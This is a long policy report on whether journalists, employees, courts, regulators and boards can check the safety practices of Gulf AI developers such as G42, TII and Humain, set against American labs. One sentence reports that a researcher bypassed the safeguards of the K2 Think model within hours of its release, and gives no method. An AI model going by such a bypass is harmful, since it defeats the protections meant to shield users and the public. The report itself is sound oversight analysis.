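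Another IMI newspaper, Al Roeya, closed in 2022 after publishing a fairly mild story about how people were coping with high petrol prices, including some who drove to Oman to fill up. The Associated Press reported that the paper's editors faced questioning over the article and that dozens of staff lost their jobs within weeks. IMI denied any connection and said it was replacing the paper with an Arabic business outlet run with CNN. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Journalists at other IMI titles could reasonably conclude that a story embarrassing a company chaired by the owner's brother would be riskier than one about petrol prices.

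Humain's position in the Saudi press is even stronger. In September 2025, its owner, the Public Investment Fund, took a controlling 54% stake in MBC, the region's largest broadcaster, according to State Media Monitor's page on Saudi Arabia. The other large commercial group, the Saudi Research and Media Group, publishes Arab News and Asharq Al-Awsat. Its controlling ownership also leads back to the fund through state-linked financial institutions, according to State Media Monitor's *Saudi Research and Media Group (SRMG)* (2026).

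### What foreign reporters have uncovered

Foreign newspapers have had more success, most famously with ToTok, a free messaging app that spread quickly in 2019 in the UAE, where the government had long blocked calls on WhatsApp and FaceTime. Emirati media promoted it as a way for expatriates to call home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Popular United Arab Emirates chat app ToTok is a government spy tool* (2019). Mazzetti, Perlroth and Bergman (2019) reported in the New York Times article *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool* that the UAE government was using the app to try to track its users' conversations, movements and relationships. They relied on American officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment, and on the newspaper's own investigation of the app and its developers.

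Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores, and Google cited a "policy issue", according to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019). The two American companies imposed this penalty on the app's makers without help from an Emirati regulator or court.

The Times had linked ToTok's developer to DarkMatter, an Abu Dhabi cyber-intelligence company that had employed former American spies on a state hacking operation called Project Raven. Soon afterwards, in January 2020, the Associated Press reported that company filings tied the app to G42. G42 denied any connection with DarkMatter, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's article on the company and so a weak source. A denial about DarkMatter would not rebut the main accusation, that the government could follow what ToTok's users said and did.

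The Emirati authorities could not control much of the evidence in the ToTok case. American intelligence officials had studied the app, and anyone with a phone could download it and examine how it behaved. But if G42 failed to test a model for biological risks, the only evidence might be an empty row in an internal spreadsheet that few employees can open, and foreign intelligence agencies would have little reason to look for it.

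In November 2023, the Times published another report on G42, covering American intelligence concerns about its work with Huawei and other Chinese companies. Xiao told an Abu Dhabi conference that he had not read the article but had got "the gist", according to The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations*. A congressional committee's letter to the US Commerce Department raised similar concerns. G42's *Statement on the New York Times article* "categorically" denied both sets of allegations and said the company's strategy since 2022 had been to align with American partners and avoid Chinese ones.

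By February 2024 Xiao was saying that G42 had sold all its investments in China. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) described this as an attempt to calm American concerns. It is uncertain how much credit the Times deserves, because if G42 had already decided to divest in 2022, the newspaper may only have sped up the decision or made it public. The congressional letter probably mattered more, because it urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions, and G42 needed American technology. Even so, G42 was answering to a foreign newspaper and a foreign legislature much as an American company would.

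The ToTok story was about surveillance, and the 2023 report was about China. American reporters have also covered financial links, including those the Senate Banking Committee has documented between Sheikh Tahnoon and World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company tied to the Trump family. These prominent stories are too few to establish how often foreign reporters ask whether Gulf models are safe, but at least one report has clearly addressed the question. In September 2025 Dark Reading, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a researcher had got past the safeguards of K2 Think, the reasoning model from MBZUAI and G42, within hours of its release.

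If the pattern is real, it may have more to do with the models than with the press. Editors in New York have good reasons to follow a model that can break into real companies, and fewer to follow a less capable one. Coverage could increase if Gulf models caught up. American officials also have their own motives for talking to reporters about Chinese technology or Emirati spying, but no obvious motive for discussing G42's biological tests.

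Answers to questions about safety have been thin. At the same 2023 conference, Xiao said that the safety of G42's AI systems was "fairly well addressed", without giving specifics. He seems to have meant data security rather than tests for dangerous abilities. G42 has since published its framework, so a reporter could now ask a more specific question. To check the answer, the reporter would probably need an internal document or an employee willing to talk.

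## Can employees warn the public or resign in protest?

Employees who are willing to talk matter more to outsiders in AI safety than in many other industries. A factory's neighbours can test the river if it dumps chemicals, but if an AI developer skips a safety test, probably only the engineers who should have run it and the managers who decided not to wait will know.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date, which nobody could have discovered by using the model. One source complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

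### What employees of American developers have made public

Several safety researchers left OpenAI that spring. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling much more capable future systems, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement that Vox exposed, risking nearly $2 million in shares, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

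In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risks and to set up anonymous reporting channels. They also asked companies, according to the website AI for Less Suffering, not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, a protection few whistleblower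 laws offer.

A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Both companies told CNN they agreed with the general idea, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The letter is therefore poor evidence that employees can defy their managers. It also contains no confidential facts.

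Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees probably took a bigger risk when they signed a letter about military AI. They accused US officials of pressing AI companies to abandon ethical limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Their employers were reportedly negotiating for the military work that Anthropic had turned down, so the signatories were opposing their government and possibly their managers.

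Jacob Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In posts on X he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that executives who choose their words to sound sensible in the press express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Coxon left after four months, two months short of qualifying for any shares, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

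Coxon worried that companies might skip oversight steps as the pressure grew, but he did not expose a broken promise. He told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

Coxon's resignation still started a public argument that Anthropic could not control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a Reuters story, describes alarm growing after the resignation while senators negotiated an AI safety bill. The heads of several large AI companies had also just called for slower development, so the resignation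 was at most one cause of that alarm.

None of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day worked for G42, TII, MBZUAI or Humain, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted online. The list includes employers even for the 267 people who withheld their names. All but 18 of the 1,134 worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, and the 18 included one anonymous Mistral employee. About 190 more people signed over the next few days, and an employee of a Gulf developer could be among them.

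The lack of Gulf signatories is weak evidence of fear, because the letter came from staff of frontier companies and asked Washington to act. There is also no well-known case of anyone resigning from a Gulf developer over AI safety. Fear could explain that, but the staff may instead see little danger in models well behind the frontier.

### Who may receive a warning

Whistleblower laws in the United States and the Gulf mostly protect people who warn their employer or the authorities, and give much less protection to anyone who goes to a newspaper. European Union law gives them more. In the table, ADGM stands for Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own civil and commercial law.

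| Protection | Who may receive the warning | Does it protect telling the public? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on it | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | The employer or public authorities | Yes, under certain conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer | No |
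| G42's hotline and non-retaliation policy | G42, through an outside operator | Not according to G42's description |
| ADGM's 2024 whistleblower regulations | The employer, its auditor, regulators or law enforcement | No |
| Saudi Arabia's 2024 whistleblower law | The authorities | No |

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law itself. The second protection is useful because the law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an employee who reports a skipped test may be reporting a legal violation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone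 who uses it.

The main gap in SB 53 is that its special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the missing test would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers employees generally but mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A person can go to the press if the authorities have not acted properly on a report within the time allowed, usually three months. They can also go straight to the press if the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little chance of success. The directive doesn't help with dangers that are still legal, which was the main complaint in the "Right to Warn"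 letter.

The American bill would partly fill that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it is still pending.

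Even a good law can be hard to use. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other staff will notice. They may be right about the effect on staff, but without proof of retaliation, OpenAI could also be telling the truth.

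G42's protections look quite similar to the internal channel that SB 53 requires. Its anonymous hotline, G42 Voice, is open to employees, partners and others with concerns about how the company develops or uses AI. An outside company runs the hotline, which should make it harder for a manager to find out who called. G42 also has a Whistleblowing and Non-Retaliation Policy, and its Executive Council is responsible for ensuring that staff have incentives to raise concerns internally.

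If an engineer used the hotline to report that a team was about to skip a biological test, G42's Review Committee could investigate and, in an extreme case, halt the project. But G42's description of the hotline doesn't include the number of reports or their outcomes, so outsiders can't tell whether staff trust it. The engineer would also have to rely on G42 to keep its promise not to retaliate. If G42 ignored the report, the public would not hear about it.

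ADGM's regulations are legally binding and protect whistleblowers from dismissal and breach-of-contract claims. They apply to companies registered in the zone, which appear to include G42's holding company but not TII. They mainly concern financial crime and breaches of the zone's own rules, so they probably would not protect someone who reported a skipped safety test that violated only a voluntary framework. Federal criminal law also applies in the zone, and ADGM cannot exempt anyone from it.

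Saudi Arabia's whistleblower law mainly covers criminal cases. It lets the authorities hide a person's identity, move them to another job or home, and provide physical protection. This could greatly help someone reporting bribery at a state company. However, a broken safety promise at Humain would not obviously be a crime, and Humain has published no such promise.

Protecting only warnings to the authorities has different effects in the two regions. A worried Anthropic employee can go to California's attorney general, an elected official whom Anthropic does not control. A TII employee who went to the authorities in Abu Dhabi would be complaining about one part of the government to another. Officials there might well take the warning seriously, especially if they thought the model was dangerous, but they would have less reason to tell the public.

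### What an employee in the Gulf risks

The most serious legal risk for an employee in Abu Dhabi is a long prison sentence under the UAE's cybercrime law for leaking confidential data. An engineer who described a skipped test without handing over files might face a lesser charge under the penal code, which makes it a crime to reveal a secret learned through one's profession. In Saudi Arabia, a 2011 law sets a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for disclosing classified official information. It is unclear whether that law would cover test results at a state-owned company such as Humain.

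Employees who leak also face legal risk in the United States. A developer can sue them for revealing trade secrets, and stealing trade secrets for someone's economic benefit is a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison. But federal law gives immunity to people who pass a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation. The UAE cybercrime law's article on company data has no such exception.

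Most workers in the UAE are foreigners, and many depend on their employer for the right to live there. Someone who resigns usually has between one and six months to find a new sponsor or leave, which can mean taking children out of school and giving up a home. The United States has a similar rule for foreign researchers on an H-1B visa, the most common type for skilled workers, who generally have 60 days after losing a job. The UAE also offers ten-year "golden visas" that don't require an employer's sponsorship, and many senior AI researchers would probably qualify for one.

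The state can deport foreigners, including golden visa holders, on public-interest grounds without a court ruling. The United States also revoked some foreign students' visas over their political speech in 2025, but the students could challenge the government in independent courts, and several won early rulings.

Leaving the Gulf is usually easy, but the exceptions are serious. Since 2021 Saudi Arabia has let most foreign employees of private companies travel abroad without their employer's permission. The authorities can still impose travel bans. Saad Almadi, a Saudi-American retiree, went to prison over tweets he had posted from Florida, and after his release in 2023 a travel ban kept him in the kingdom until November 2025. Almadi had criticised the government, so his treatment is only a rough guide to what a Humain engineer could expect.

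An open letter would be risky even if it revealed no secrets. In March 2011, 133 Emiratis signed a petition asking their rulers for an elected parliament with real powers, and the authorities later imprisoned several of the signatories. A letter on AI testing would be much less threatening, and officials might welcome one that praised the country's leadership on safety. But if G42 staff accused the government of pushing them to drop ethical limits, as Google and OpenAI employees accused Washington of doing, they would be criticising both the state and the company's chair.

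### Project Raven

The best-known warning from inside Abu Dhabi's technology sector came from Lori Stroud, a former analyst for the US National Security Agency. She moved to the UAE in 2014 to work on Project Raven, a state hacking operation that DarkMatter later took over from an American contractor. The team broke into the phones and computers of people the government wanted to watch, including Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist who had signed the 2011 petition.

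Stroud stayed for years while the operation targeted activists and journalists. She objected to her managers in 2017, when she found that it was also collecting information on Americans. By her account, they put her on leave when she kept asking questions, and she lost her phones and passport. She could not leave the country for about two months. After returning to the United States, she contacted the FBI. In January 2019, Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters published her story, supported by other former operatives and internal documents.

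Her internal complaint had ended her career there and achieved nothing else. DarkMatter was running an intelligence operation, so it probably treated her more harshly than TII would treat an engineer worried about a test. UAE labour law also bars employers from withholding workers' documents. That rule would give limited protection to an employee who had annoyed the security services, and G42's chair is the country's national security adviser.

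The consequences came from the United States, as they had with ToTok. In 2021 three former American intelligence operatives who had worked for DarkMatter agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges over hacking and the export of military technology. The case had no Emirati defendants. American prosecutors had jurisdiction because the three men were subject to American law, and a strong motive because the operation had targeted Americans. They would have much weaker grounds and less motive to act if a developer in Abu Dhabi skipped a biological safety test.

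Stroud also had an American passport and a home outside the UAE. An Emirati engineer would have to go into exile to speak as freely, perhaps leaving relatives behind. But Gulf developers recruit heavily abroad, so many of the people who know how they test their models will eventually live elsewhere. A former employee in London or Bangalore could talk to a reporter with much less fear of arrest, though he might no longer feel safe traveling through Dubai.

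Some MBZUAI staff could speak out without first leaving their jobs, because the university's Institute of Foundation Models has laboratories in California and Paris. A researcher in California could speak to a local newspaper without breaking UAE law. She could still be fired, and SB 53 might not protect her, because it covers only developers that train models with a very large amount of computing power, and the K2 models probably fall short of that. But she would be much less likely to be jailed than a colleague in the UAE.

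## Can courts, regulators and legislators force the facts out?

Courts, regulators and legislators in the United States and Europe can order a developer to produce documents or answer questions under oath, so outsiders don't always need an employee who is willing to talk. They have used these powers repeatedly on American AI companies. New laws in California and the European Union also require the largest developers to disclose some of their safety work, even if there has been no scandal. Gulf developers face little of this at home. The California and EU laws could apply to them in principle, but most of their models are probably too small to qualify.

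### How outsiders get documents from American developers

In an American lawsuit, most disclosure happens in a stage called discovery. Once a court has declined to dismiss a claim, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge can penalise a party that withholds evidence. Much of the material stays private unless someone uses it in a court filing or at trial.

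Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much a court case can reveal. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, along with the personal diaries of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In a deposition before the trial, another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to board members accusing Sam Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Little of this concerned safety tests, but it helps outsiders judge how far to trust what OpenAI's leaders say.

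Musk lost his suit against OpenAI in May 2026. The jury took about 90 minutes to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust question was still unresolved, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case About* (2026). The case exposed a great deal but imposed no legal penalty. It also depended on a very rich plaintiff with a rival company and a personal claim.

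Families with far less money have sued too. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint repeats the Washington Post's allegation that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests. The newspaper had to rely on sources, but the Raines' lawyers can demand the test records. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death and argues that he misused the product.

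Discovery can be hard on plaintiffs as well. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended their son's memorial. A settlement can also end a case before the public sees the evidence. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several such cases, including one brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices without an injured plaintiff. If a developer told customers that it tested every model for biological risks and then skipped a test, the FTC could argue that the developer had deceived them, even though no law required the test.

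On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. It wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing material, and reportedly plans to question their top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over alleged breaches of consumer protection law the day before the FTC sent the demands.

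The public may not see the results for a long time. The FTC generally has to keep what it collects confidential unless it uses the material in a case or a report. In January 2024 the FTC gave five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, 45 days to answer questions about their investment deals. It published its staff report a year later.

Legislators work more openly. A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, although most witnesses come by invitation. Lying to Congress is a crime. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the company's security. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. An outsider couldn't have discovered this by using ChatGPT. Outsiders have no comparable information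 about how well G42 protects its models.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require some routine disclosure. Both apply their strictest rules to models whose training used a very large number of basic calculations.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission |
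| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million a year, including affiliates | None |
| Safety framework | The developer must publish it and follow it | The developer must assess and reduce severe risks; a voluntary code calls for a written framework |
| Test results | Summary published with each new frontier model | Documentation for the Commission |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the Commission without undue delay |
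| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | European Commission |

SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding, so a large developer that skips a promised test breaks the law even if nobody is hurt. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risks and about compliance with the framework. But a company can still write a weak framework and follow it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also trivial for OpenAI or Google.

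The EU can impose much larger fines, and its disclosure rules require developers to tell the regulator more than the public. The Commission can demand a developer's documents, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It gained these enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, so they have hardly any track record.

The voluntary code in the table is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary where that helps reduce risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in full, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories did not include G42, TII, MBZUAI or Humain, and none of them is known to have signed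 since. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets the law.

### Do these laws reach a Gulf developer?

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Uploading a model to a public website where Europeans can download it can count as putting it on the market. SB 53 does not limit its definition of a developer to Californian or American companies, and it has no exemption for open-weight models. California would still have to show that a foreign developer had enough dealings with the state for Californian courts to hear the case. That would probably be easier with MBZUAI, which has a laboratory there, than with TII.

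The amount of computation used in training is the bigger obstacle. A common rule of thumb puts training operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. TII trained Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a third of the EU threshold and about 4% of California's. The largest Falcon-H1 model is much smaller, but TII trained it on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the estimate is almost the same.

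MBZUAI's K2 Horizon might be an exception in Europe. If training used all 375 billion parameters of its largest model for every token, it would pass the EU compute threshold after about 4.4 trillion tokens, which is not many by current standards. It would pass California's after about 44 trillion. However, many models of this size use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, and if this one does too, its training compute would be proportionally lower. MBZUAI has published the training data and methods, so an outsider should be able to calculate the actual figure.

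The answer matters because the AI Act exempts developers from most of the paperwork for models released under a genuinely free licence, but only below the threshold. Even then, they need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If K2 Horizon were above the threshold, MBZUAI would also have to notify the Commission, test the model for severe risks and appoint an authorised representative in the EU. It might try to rely on the Act's exemption for scientific research, but that covers only models made solely for research, and anyone can use K2 Horizon for anything the licence allows.

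The authorised representative could itself be a useful outside check. It must keep the developer's technical documents and give them to the AI Office on request. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Although a Gulf developer would choose and pay its representative, the representative would be bound by European law.

SB 53's revenue threshold would probably not exempt G42 or Humain if they trained a large enough model, because the law combines the revenue of companies under the same control. G42's listed subsidiary Presight alone took in about $600 million in 2024, and Humain shares an owner with many of Saudi Arabia's largest companies. It is less clear how California would count the revenue of a state university or a government research institute.

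Even if a model clearly fell under either law, enforcement could be difficult. The Commission could fine TII, but an Abu Dhabi court might not help it collect. The Commission could also order TII to withdraw a model from Europe. That would work well against a paid service but badly against weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. These powers would matter most to a developer that wanted European customers.

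### The rules at home

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have a law that requires developers to test frontier models or publish a safety framework. The UAE has a minister for AI and, since 2024, a voluntary charter of twelve principles that include safety and human oversight. The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council is responsible for AI policy in Abu Dhabi, and its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs G42. The council's Saudi counterpart, the Saudi Data and AI Authority, built the first ALLaM models before Humain took them over. The authority has published voluntary ethics principles and guidelines on generative AI.

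Both countries have data protection laws that apply to AI, and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone, has a binding rule on AI systems that process personal data. None of these would require G42 to test a model for biological risks, although either government could quickly introduce such a requirement by decree.

A person injured by an AI product could sue for compensation in either country. Someone who only suspected that TII had skipped a test would probably have no case, because there would be no injury to compensate. Most private lawsuits in the United States also require an injury, but regulators and attorneys general there partly fill the gap. An NGO would face a further problem, because both Gulf states tightly restrict independent groups.

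Even an injured plaintiff would struggle to get internal documents. Ordinary UAE courts can order a party to produce particular documents, but they don't have broad American-style discovery. The best local route may be the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, which apply English common law and can order wider disclosure. If they heard a dispute between G42 and a business customer, for example, the customer could ask for records of how G42 had tested its product. But these courts have no general power to investigate on the public's behalf.

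### Suing in a foreign court

People who can't get a fair hearing in the Gulf have tried suing abroad. Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, sued DarkMatter and three of its former executives in Oregon in December 2021. She accuses them of hacking her iPhone as part of Project Raven, the operation that Lori Stroud exposed. Alhathloul says the hack led to her arrest in the UAE and her transfer to Saudi Arabia, where she says interrogators tortured her. DarkMatter denies hacking her phone.

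Alhathloul's first complaint failed because the judge, Karin Immergut, found too little connection with the United States. Alhathloul then added allegations that she had carried the phone on a five-day American visit in 2017 while the defendants were taking data from it, and that DarkMatter had bought hacking tools from American companies and hidden its activity behind American servers. In her *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), Immergut let the hacking claims go ahead but dismissed a separate claim of persecution, partly because it could damage relations with the UAE.

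The case has also shown the limits of discovery. The court allowed Alhathloul to question the three former executives remotely and to seek evidence of DarkMatter's American connections. DarkMatter replied that it no longer had its corporate records, apart from some accounting documents and papers needed to close the company. The defendants say any surviving records are probably under the Emirati government's control. Much of Alhathloul's evidence therefore comes from Reuters's reporting and from facts the three men accepted in their 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, whereas Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's diary through discovery.

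Immergut's August 2025 decision appears to be the latest substantive ruling. The defendants asked for permission to appeal immediately, but the case was still before her that October, when DarkMatter filed its formal answer (DarkMatter Group, 2025). The company now claims immunity on the ground that it acted as an agent of the UAE. That defence looks weak, because in 2021 the federal appeals court that covers Oregon rejected a similar claim from NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, and held that a private company cannot claim a foreign state's immunity in this way.

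Some Gulf AI developers have a better claim to immunity than DarkMatter. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign states and their agencies from most American lawsuits, and TII and MBZUAI would probably qualify as agencies of Abu Dhabi. A company can qualify if a state directly owns most of its shares, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that subsidiaries of a state-owned company do not qualify through that ownership alone. Humain belongs to a sovereign fund, so a court might treat it as an ordinary company unless Humain could show that it performed a public function. G42 would probably have an even weaker claim because it has both state and private shareholders.

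The most important exception to immunity lets people sue a foreign state over its commercial activity if that activity has a sufficient connection with the United States. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by what the state did, regardless of its reasons. Selling access to a chatbot is commerce even if the government's aim is national prestige, so an American customer could probably sue TII or Humain over a harmful product.

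A federal judge in California ordered the Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain, and the fund's governor to provide documents and testimony in the legal fight between the PGA Tour and LIV Golf, a league the fund paid for. The fund claimed immunity, but in 2023 the court found that its role in LIV was commercial. The fund appealed, and the two sides dropped the case before a higher court could decide. The order is still a good sign that American discovery can sometimes reach a Saudi state investor.

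The exception gives much less protection to someone who raises a safety concern inside a state institution. Scott Nelson, an American engineer at a government hospital in Riyadh, reported fire hazards in its gas lines in 1984. He said Saudi agents then jailed him for 39 days and tortured him. Running a hospital and hiring staff may be commercial, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that Nelson's claims were about the actions of the police, whose powers belong only to a state, so the exception did not cover them. A Humain engineer whom the Saudi authorities arrested for exposing a skipped test would probably face the same obstacle.

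Immunity also protected the UAE in a recent case about an alleged smear campaign. Hazim Nada, an oil trader, accused the country and its president of directing a Swiss private intelligence firm that ruined his business. A federal judge in Washington dismissed the claim against the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *UAE Wins Dismissal of Oil Trader's Lawsuit Alleging Smears*. Fortune (2025) noted that American courts have treated Saudi Arabia's crown prince, who launched Humain, as personally immune.

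British courts have become more open to claims against foreign states over hacking. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that Bahrain had no immunity from a claim that it had remotely spied on people in the UK, according to WilmerHale's *UK Supreme Court Holds That Foreign States Carrying Out Spyware and Hacking* (2026). American courts have generally required more of the wrongdoing to take place on American soil. Smalley's *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (2026) reports that a California judge dismissed the journalists' case against NSO Group on 30 September 2026. They had argued that the attacks used infrastructure in California, but the court was not persuaded that it had jurisdiction.

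All these plaintiffs claimed that someone had harmed them personally. If G42 skipped a biological test and no harm followed, an American or British court would probably have no claim to hear, whatever the rules on immunity. If a Gulf model did injure someone in California, a lawsuit could force the release of the test records, as long as the developer had kept them and its government let it hand them over.

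## Who can overrule the people in charge?

Courts mostly step in after a product has hurt someone, but a board of directors can act earlier. If it learns that staff have skipped a test for biological risks, it can postpone the release or dismiss the chief executive who approved it. Boards meet in private, so the public learns little from them, but they may be the only people who can overrule a manager before a model is released.

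A board counts as independent here if it gets accurate information about the models, has the power to stop a release, and has members whom neither the chief executive nor any dominant owner or chair can remove.

### OpenAI's board and its failed dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a non-profit board with no duty to make money for shareholders controlled OpenAI. It dismissed Altman because, it said, he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*). He was back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Only Adam D'Angelo stayed on from the old board, according to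 Observer's *Inside OpenAI’s 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024).

The board gave way because it would otherwise have governed a company with hardly any staff, not because a court overturned its decision. The directors had also explained the decision so vaguely that employees had little reason to take their side.

The board had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. A law firm's review for OpenAI found in 2024 that the dismissal had not been about product safety, so the episode is only a rough guide to what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model. Some of the same employees might support the board's decision in that case.

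OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025, which means its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of that stake. Its board can dismiss the company's directors, according to a letter from OpenAI's lawyers published in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

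The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which Altman led when OpenAI created it in May 2024. By September he had left it, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had taken over. Managers must brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Part of this is binding under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, which requires a committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

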